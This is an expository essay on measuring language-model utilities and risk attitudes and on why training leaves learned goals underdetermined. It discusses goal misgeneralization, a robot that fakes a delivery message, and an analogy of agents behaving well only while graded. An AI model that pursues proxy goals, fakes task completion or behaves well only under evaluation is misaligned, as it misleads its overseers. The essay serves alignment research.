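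A related experiment used 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two final states. One starting state might have a 70% chance of leading to the good final state and the other a 20% chance. If a model values the starting states only for where they lead, and doesn't discount, their utilities should lie 70% and 20% of the way from the utility of the bad final state to that of the good one. Larger models fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

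### When the model always picks "A"

Models sometimes choose the option labelled "A" whichever outcome it describes. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of outcomes in both orders and average the choice frequencies, so a model that always picks "A" counts as indifferent. They found that averaging made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better, and concluded that models express indifference by picking "A" in both orders.

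Averaging frequencies over the two orders can, however, make a preference look much weaker than it is. Suppose a model's logits favour the letter "A" by 5 and outcome x over outcome y by 1. It picks "A" 99.75% of the time when "A" is x, and 98.2% of the time when "A" is y. On average, it picks x 50.8% of the time, so the estimated log odds are 0.03, while the true difference is 1. In ten samples from each order, the model would usually pick "A" all twenty times.

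Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by averaging log odds. The log odds for x are 6 in one order and −4 in the other, so the average is 1. Given enough data, both methods recover the ranking, but they can give very different distances.

### Logits as utilities

Buchanan and Foster studied 12 models. They read the logits of seven models with downloadable weights and estimated choice probabilities for five closed models, mostly by repeated sampling. Each question described two portfolios by their expected returns and standard deviations, and the model answered with one letter.

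The ranking was close to perfect in most models. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one with a lower return and higher risk. Eleven of the 12 models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, where 1 is perfect, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

The distances were much less stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two, which should not change the odds between those two. The sampling rule guarantees this within a single prompt, but adding a portfolio changes the prompt, which can change the logits. Their stability score is 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the shift grows. It ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

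These scores depend on the size of a model's logits. One percentage point of expected return corresponds to 1.482 logits in Gemma 4 but only 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the same shift in utility changes Gemma's odds far more. We can convert each average score into a typical shift in the odds, and then into percentage points of expected return, but only roughly, because an average hides differences between menus.

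| Model | Score | Odds change by a factor of | Logits per point of return | Shift in points of return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15.4 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 5.2 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 5.1 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 2.1 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 1.6 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 1.4 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
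| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2 | 0.039 | 4.1 |

Measured this way, Gemma 4 has the smallest shift of the seven, although it has the lowest score. No model's shift is close to zero, so the gap in logits between two portfolios is not a fixed utility difference. The ratios of utility differences would stay the same if the third option multiplied all gaps by the same factor, but the score can't detect whether it does. At zero temperature, the shift would rarely change a choice unless the two portfolios' logits were nearly equal.

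### Estimating and changing attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's attitude to risk. They assumed that the model ranks portfolios by

μ − β · (σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent and σ the standard deviation. This is the expected value of x − βx² for a return of x, so β describes the curvature of the utility function. All 12 models had a positive β, which means that they were averse to risk. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

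For example, a model choosing between a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% and a 14% return with a standard deviation of 40% should prefer the second if β is below about 0.005. Qwen 3 8B would therefore take the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

This estimate depends less on the noise than the table does. A portfolio is a lottery over returns, so a ranking of portfolios is enough to determine β if the formula is right. The logits make the ranking easier to measure, and multiplying them all by a constant leaves β unchanged. But the formula can only be an approximation, because with Ministral's β, utility peaks at a return of about 44% and then falls, which makes little sense for money.

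In a final experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. They calculated the logit gaps implied by a target β and adjusted the model's weights to reproduce them. On new menus, the estimated β was 0.000087 for a model trained towards 0.0001 and 0.00456 for one trained towards 0.0045. Both targets fall just outside the 95% confidence intervals, but only because those intervals are very narrow.

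The experiment shows that developers can train a particular attitude to risk into a model, and that the method can recover it. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the method assumes that logit gaps match utility differences. The training made them match here, but they may not match in a model without such training.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, also rely on an assumed choice rule. They gave Gemma 2 9B 3,000 choices between gambles over $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a random new one replaced the other. If the model follows the logit rule, the frequency with which it keeps a gamble of utility u is proportional to exp(u/τ), so the logarithm of that frequency gives the utility. Under expected utility, gambles with equal frequencies would lie on straight, parallel lines when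 plotted by their probabilities. Zhu and colleagues used the frequencies to find a direction in the model's activations that made it more or less willing to gamble.

### Tests of the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms directly. They had each model output its highest-scoring token at every step, so repeating a prompt would give the same answer. Any cardinal information therefore had to come from the lotteries.

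To test completeness, they swapped the order of the options and checked whether the model gave the same answer. For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three options. For continuity, they offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in five-point steps. A consistent model should switch from the certain $20 to the gamble only once. For independence, they mixed both options with a common third lottery and checked whether the preference reversed.

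Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. For completeness and transitivity, this is evidence of a more coherent ranking. The other two results are harder to interpret as evidence about a model's own utilities, because the prompts used for them told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction will place $20 halfway between $10 and $30, even if it would choose differently without the instruction.

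In a separate experiment with gambles and sure amounts from $10 to $100, the researchers gave no such instruction. When Qwen3-4B reasoned first, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount, and the model's fitted utility function was close to a straight line. Models that answered without reasoning often responded only weakly to the average payoff, so their choices gave little information about the shape of any utility function.

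A model's measured attitude to risk may depend on how it answers. Buchanan and Foster found Qwen 3 8B averse to risk when it answered with one token. Tak and colleagues included the same model with reasoning turned on, and found that reasoning models were typically close to risk-neutral. The two studies also used different questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to reasoning. Prompts can also change the result, since models told to act afraid almost never gambled.

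In one published example, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned that it couldn't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", which raises doubts about whether such answers express a preference at all.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the utilities measured in this way predict what models do in other tasks. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas: political policies, and lives saved, grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. They then fitted Thurstone's model to each of the 28 combinations of model and area. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices well, with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

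The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In each pair of texts, one was written for an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models, blind to the outcomes, judged which text was better.

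Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. It did not win more often when the difference in utility was larger. The result was similar for essays when the models could reason before writing.

The models could write better, since their texts won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. They also responded to some consequences, since texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts written for no stated cause.

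An agent that maximised expected utility over these outcomes would have a reason to work harder for the ones it prefers, if effort has some disutility and improves its chance of winning. A model might not work harder because it assigns a low probability to the sponsor existing, in which case the outcome hardly depends on its work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere. Because of the cost, they didn't test the most capable models.

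Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer connection between utilities and unrestricted answers. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. These answers still only state a preference. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks, models had to act on a preference by writing a better essay to bring about an outcome, and neither the ranking nor the size of the utility differences predicted how well they performed.

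## What random training environments add to fixing a learned goal

An observer tries to work out a robot's utility function from its choices. In training, the reward function is given, and an algorithm adjusts the robot until its choices earn enough reward. An observer can learn a lot from a choice that has almost no effect on training, because only mistakes that reduce the reward lead to adjustments.

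Suppose the robot's operator gives a reward of 1 for a delivery, b for ending at the depot and 0 for a loss. Assume for now that the trained robot maximises expected utility, with u(A) = 1, u(C) = 0 and u(B) = b′. How close to b does training force b′ to be?

### The average cost of a wrong value

If every option has a certain result, any b′ between 0 and 1 gives the right choice from every menu. When b is 0.5, a robot with b′ = 0.01 earns as much reward as a robot with b′ = 0.5, so training doesn't favour either. (This holds for single trips. If rewards add up over several trips, a choice between two depot drops and a delivery plus a loss can separate the two robots.)

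Now let the robot choose on each trip between the depot and a road, whose chance of delivery p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The robot should cross when p is above b, but it crosses when p is above b′. If b′ is too high, the robot makes a mistake whenever p lies between b and b′. It goes to the depot and earns b, although crossing would have earned p on average, so the mistake costs p − b. The average loss over all roads is

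∫ (p − b) dp, from p = b to p = b′, which equals (b′ − b)²/2.

This is the area of a triangle whose base and height are both b′ − b. If b′ is too low, the robot crosses roads it should avoid, and the loss is the same.

Training rarely reaches the exact optimum. If it stops once the average loss is at most 0.005, then (b′ − b)² is at most 0.01, and b′ can be wrong by as much as 0.1. If b is 0.5, the best possible policy earns 0.625 per trip, and a robot with b′ = 0.6 earns 99.2% of that. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 would require an average loss of 0.00005, a hundred times smaller.

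Random roads therefore add cardinal information, narrowing b′ from anywhere between 0 and 1 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Narrowing it further quickly becomes difficult.

### Why informative choices are cheap to get wrong

A robot with b′ = 0.51 chooses differently from one with b′ = 0.5 only on roads with chances between 50% and 51%. If p is uniform, these make up 1% of roads, and the loss from a mistake on any of them is at most 0.01. As b′ approaches b, mistakes become rarer and smaller, so the average loss depends on the square of the error.

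An observer calibrating the depot doesn't have this problem, because the answer to a close question counts as much as any other. Seven well-chosen roads narrowed u(B) to an interval of width 0.008. In training on uniformly random roads, an error of 0.008 reduces average utility by only 0.000032 per trip.

Chance also makes small differences hard to detect for an algorithm that learns from individual trips. On a 51% road, each crossing earns either 1 or 0, and the average is only 0.01 above the depot's 0.5. This difference takes about 10,000 crossings to reach two standard errors, compared with three crossings on a 90% road.

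### The odds that training covers

If some chances of delivery are more common than others, the loss from a small error is about f(b) · (b′ − b)²/2, where f(b) is the density of roads whose chance of delivery is near b. For example, drawing p uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6 makes roads near 0.5 five times as common. If b is 0.5, a loss of 0.005 then means that b′ differs from b by at most about 0.045.

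Poor coverage can remove the pressure. Suppose b is 0.5 and training includes only roads with chances of 10% and 90%. Every b′ between 0.1 and 0.9 leads to the right choice on both roads, so the loss is zero throughout this range and longer training doesn't narrow it. Outside the range, the loss rises sharply. A robot with b′ = 0.05 loses 0.4 on every 10% road, or 0.2 on average if the two roads are equally common.

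Statisticians use the same calculation to score forecasts. Suppose people use a forecast to decide whether to act, and each has a threshold above which the stated probability leads them to act. A wrong forecast harms only those whose thresholds lie between the stated probability and the true one. These people know their utilities but may have the wrong probability, which is the reverse of the robot's situation. In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Reid and Williamson express the regret from a wrong forecast as an average over thresholds.

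A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that it is best to state one's true belief. Leonard Savage characterised these rules in 1971. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) explains that under Savage's result, each rule corresponds to a collection of future decisions, and the curvature of a function that defines the rule gives the density of decisions near each threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that squared error corresponds to uniformly distributed thresholds, while log loss weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is largest near 0 and 1.

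If the chances on the robot's roads range from 1% to 99% and occur in proportion to the log-loss weights, roads with chances near 50% are relatively rare. With b = 0.5, an average loss of 0.005 then allows an error of about 0.15, compared with 0.1 for uniformly distributed chances.

### What gambles leave open

Even if training covers every probability of delivery, it can leave parts of the utility function undetermined. Suppose the robot gets a new option after training, leaving the parcel with a neighbour. No training gamble included this outcome, so its utility doesn't affect the training loss. Expected utility theory doesn't determine that utility either, because it allows any number for a new outcome.

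The same problem arises for returns above the training range. Suppose a robot's utility depends on its total return over a shift, and it can never earn more than 10 in a training shift. A linear robot's utility equals its return. A capped robot's utility is the same up to 10 and stays at 10 for higher returns. The two make identical choices in training, however many gambles it includes. If they can later choose between a sure return of 10 and an even chance of 30 or 0, the linear robot values the gamble at 15 and takes it, while the capped robot values it at 5 and takes the sure return.

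A third difficulty is that some features always occur together in training. For example, the customer's app shows "delivered" exactly when the parcel arrives. The robot might assign utility w to the parcel's arrival and 1 − w to the app's message. A successful delivery then has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0 for every w, so w doesn't affect the robot's choices between training lotteries. Changing the odds changes how often the parcel and the message appear together, but neither ever appears without the other.

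Suppose the robot later finds a way to trigger the message without delivering the parcel. It can either do this with certainty or take a road that gives it a 70% chance of delivering the parcel. A robot with w = 0.2 values the false message at 0.8 and triggers it, while a robot with w = 0.5 values it at 0.5 and takes the road.

The worst-case error that Lazzati and Metelli calculate differs between these cases. After training on uniform roads with b = 0.5 and a loss of at most 0.005, a developer's best guess for b′ is 0.5, which can be wrong by up to 0.1. The best guess for w is also 0.5, but it can be wrong by up to 0.5, and more trips of the same kind never reduce this error.

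### When the features rarely come apart

A few training trips that separate the parcel from the message may not be enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse that should find the cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal, one that produces the right behaviour in most training mazes but not in every maze the mouse may meet later.

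Their Theorem 1 concerns training that gets within ε of the highest possible average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the proxy goal can lead to the wrong behaviour in at most a fraction ε of training mazes, some policy that fully pursues the proxy meets this standard, because it loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 0.4% of training mazes, always going to the corner loses at most 0.004 on average. If the mouse then moves to mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, it may miss the cheese every time.

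Training can fail to correct a wrong depot value because each resulting mistake adds little loss. It can also fail to correct a proxy goal because the resulting mistakes are rare. Average loss is the frequency of mistakes multiplied by their average severity, so it can be small in either case.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case loss instead of the average loss. An adversary picks the mazes in which the current policy has the highest expected regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable return. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal in any mix of the available mazes.

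This objective would also fix the depot's value far more precisely. If b is 0.5 and b′ is 0.6, the adversary can choose a road with a chance just below 60%, where the robot's mistake causes a loss of almost 0.1. The worst-case loss equals the error, while the average loss is half the error squared. Tolerating a loss of 0.005 therefore allows an error of only 0.005, a twentieth of what the average-loss objective allows.

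The method works only if developers can build situations that separate the two goals and can reward the right behaviour in them. If the parcel and the message coincide in every environment developers can build, the adversary can't separate them either. Practical algorithms are also imperfect adversaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training on random simulated grid mazes led agents to pursue the proxy goal. Regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

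### Limited capacity

A robot that can't learn the right response to every situation has to get some of them wrong. Which mistakes it should make depends on how much reward it would lose from each, so cardinal information can affect its policy even when nothing in the environment is random.

Suppose the robot's camera can't distinguish two equally common junctions. Going left leads to the customer at one junction and always loses the parcel at the other, while going right always leads to the depot. A robot that could tell the junctions apart would go left at the first and right at the second for any b between 0 and 1. For the robot that can't, going left is an even gamble between a delivery and a loss, so it should go left only if b is below 0.5.

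A robot with a good camera may face a similar trade-off if its neural network is too small to learn the correct response to both junctions. Training then favours the response that loses less reward. The resulting policy depends on whether b is above or below 0.5, but the robot may have learned only to turn left, without storing a value for the depot.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) apply this reasoning to language models in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Developers often fine-tune these models on human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only these judgements can always select the model the developer likes best from those that training can reach.

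The proof considers two models that differ on two prompts, with each model giving the better response to one of them. Two developers might agree on the better response to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their labels are identical, so an algorithm has to give both developers the same result, which is wrong for one of them. In one illustration, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each, yet the labels favour the second model by two to one.

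The theorem assumes that the model has limited capacity. If training could reach a model that gives the best response to every prompt, complete ordinal labels would be enough to identify it. To show that real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on comparisons. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Since these were validation examples, some of the increases may reflect poor generalisation rather than a trade-off between examples.

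### Asking people how much a response matters

Developers commonly try to recover the strength of preferences from ordinal labels with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the same as the logit model of choice. Whitfill and Slocum object that people choose a response with a corrected spelling mistake about as reliably as one with corrected medical advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any two responses, so developers can't measure how often people choose one over the other.

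Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five labellers gave hypothetical amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that enough such data would identify the best model, provided an extra dollar always adds the same utility. The cardinal scale therefore comes from this assumption about money rather than from choices between gambles.

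They then trained one model on the amounts and another on ordinal labels with the Bradley-Terry assumption. On held-out examples, the model trained on the amounts had a 55.92% lower mean squared error in predicting willingness to pay. This shows that the amounts contain a consistent signal that the ordinal model misses. But the improvement is partly due to the choice of test, because only one of the models was trained to predict amounts.

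A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which whole model they preferred. The method trained on amounts picked a model the labeller liked at least as much as the alternative in 90.27% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the method trained on amounts succeeded 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. This is the best evidence that the amounts help with trade-offs between prompts, because people judged the result directly.

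In a simulation where a separate reward model supplied the preferences, the method trained on cardinal labels achieved a 50% higher mean reward than DPO. It did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. However, the cardinal labels were exact differences in reward, without the noise of human judgements.

Whitfill and Slocum also fine-tuned a language model on the human data:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
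| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred response, all examples equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred response, substantive differences | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts gave the preferred response about as often as the other model overall, but more often when the difference mattered and less often when it was a matter of style. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged which examples were important or substantive. One would expect this pattern if a model of limited capacity prioritizes the more valuable improvements. On Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult prompts, the relative improvement was about 55%, but both models still lost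 most comparisons.

### Dropping the expected-utility assumption

The calculation of (b′ − b)²/2 assumed that the trained robot maximises expected utility. Training that includes only choices between the depot and a road doesn't enforce this assumption. With b = 0.5, a robot that maximises the median outcome crosses when the chance of success is above 50%, and so does a robot that squares probabilities and has u(B) = 0.25. Both make the right choice on every road, so their loss is zero.

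More varied lotteries can expose robots that square probabilities or judge a lottery by its median outcome. Suppose delivery earns 1, ending at the depot earns 0.5, and failure earns 0. A route with a 40% chance of delivery that otherwise ends at the depot earns 0.7 on average, more than a road with a 65% chance of delivery and a 35% chance of failure. The robot that squares probabilities values the depot at 0.25, so it values the route at 0.25 + 0.16 · 0.75 = 0.37 and the road at about 0.42. It chooses the road and loses 0.05 on average. The median robot loses 0.04 on average when it rejects a 49% road for a lottery that earns 0.45 on average but has the depot as its median outcome.

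Training on many kinds of lotteries can therefore push a robot towards choices that maximise expected reward. As with the depot's value, training doesn't remove small departures that barely reduce reward, or large ones that it rarely tests.

Training may not penalize some violations of the axioms. Suppose the operator subtracts 1,000 from the robot's score for hitting a pedestrian, and every training road has either no risk of this or a risk of at least 1%. A robot that refuses any risk to pedestrians violates continuity. But it behaves perfectly on these roads, because even a 1% risk lowers the expected score by 10 and a delivery adds only 1. Training would penalize this robot only if some roads had risks small enough to be worth taking.

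### Can training exclude trivial utility functions?

Suppose training produces a policy that earns the maximum reward on every road. This policy is also optimal under Shah's copying function, which rewards an agent for taking the actions its policy selects. The training loss depends only on behaviour, so it is zero whether we describe the robot as valuing deliveries or as valuing those actions.

A robot with a constant utility function is indifferent between all outcomes. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it loses 0.125 per trip on uniform roads with b = 0.5, so training changes it. If it always breaks ties in favour of the rewarded action, it loses nothing. Training therefore excludes the coin-tossing policy but not the constant utility function.

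Some of Shah's critics think he overlooks how training affects a real system. An agent that pays to trade fruit in a circle might very strongly prefer histories in which it does so, but reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes would penalise circular strategies and eventually remove any such preference. On this view, we learn little about the policies that training produces from the fact that every policy fits some utility function over histories.

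The argument about training works only for preferences that reduce reward enough. Suppose the robot likes to circle the warehouse before each trip, which reduces its reward by 0.02. If training continues until the average loss is below 0.005, the robot can't keep this habit. But if it circles the warehouse before only one trip in ten, the average loss is 0.002, and the habit may survive. A preference for the left of two buttons with identical effects doesn't reduce reward at all, so training never removes it.

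Reinforcement learning can also encourage preferences about histories. Training removes preferences that conflict with the reward, and the reward may depend on actions. If the operator rewards the robot for stopping at every kerb, training encourages it to care about how it reaches the customer as well as whether the parcel arrives.

### The premise that outcomes matter

Defenders of Shah reply that the critics' argument contains two claims. The first is that an agent that cares about outcomes will avoid wasteful behaviour. The second is that the agent does care about outcomes, which coherence theorems don't establish. An agent might instead want to act at random without planning ahead, and it could satisfy that desire perfectly.

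The missing premise is that powerful AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes. Rewarding outcomes in training is a reason to accept it. Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a model's answer or finished task is correct. Competition between developers might also push AI systems toward caring about outcomes. Some of those who insist on stating the premise separately find it very plausible, but point out that no theorem guarantees it.

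In *Foom and doom 2: technical alignment is hard*, Steven Byrnes traces several of Eliezer Yudkowsky's views about advanced AI to this premise, including the view that a superintelligence would behave like a utility maximiser. A reader objected that Yudkowsky had never said all of a superintelligence's preferences would be about future outcomes, and that he might accept that some would not be.

In one example of the disagreement, students in a classroom stock market trade with play money but don't care how much they end up with. They want share prices to display their favourite numbers, so they leave obvious opportunities for others to profit. Their trades look incoherent only to someone who assumes they want money. A critic answered that these students would soon run out of money, after which more coherent traders would dominate the market.

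The market seems to select for coherence about money because traders need money to keep trading, whatever they want it for. Reward seems to play a similar role in training, which will tend to remove frequent failures that lose a lot of reward. But the students could trade sensibly while the teacher is grading their profits and return to their favourite numbers afterwards. Training on profits would not distinguish them from students who wanted money all along.

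### What the loss leaves to the learner

When several goals have equally low loss, which one the learner acquires depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they study whether a proxy goal can survive training and do not model this bias. Their first theorem therefore doesn't imply that a mouse will usually learn to go to the corner.

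The two-road example shows how much the bias can matter. Suppose an algorithm adjusts a robot's depot value, b′, only when the robot makes a mistake, and training contains only 10% and 90% roads. A robot that starts with b′ at 0.2 never changes it, while one that starts at 0.05 raises it until it just passes 0.1 and then stops. Both robots make every training choice correctly, but their final depot values depend on where they started rather than on the operator's value of 0.5. If the algorithm instead trains on uniform roads until the loss is at most 0.005, both robots end with values between 0.4 and 0.6.

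Bias could also exclude some preferences about histories. After 300 yes-or-no observations there are about 10⁹⁰ possible histories, so no physical system could store a separate, arbitrary response to each. Any such system has to treat many histories alike, which may favour policies that depend on a few general features, such as whether the parcel has arrived. Shah replies to this kind of argument that a robot that twitches at random is also easy to build. Limited size rules out policies that are too complicated to store, but many simple policies don't pursue any recognisable goal.

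Developers can try to influence the bias as well as the loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work by Starace (2023) that gives agents a plain-language description of their task, hoping they will generalise towards the intended goal. The delivery robot could be told to "bring the parcel to the customer", which mentions the parcel but not the message in the app. Whether this helps depends on how the robot has learned to interpret the instruction, since both readings earn the same reward on every training trip.
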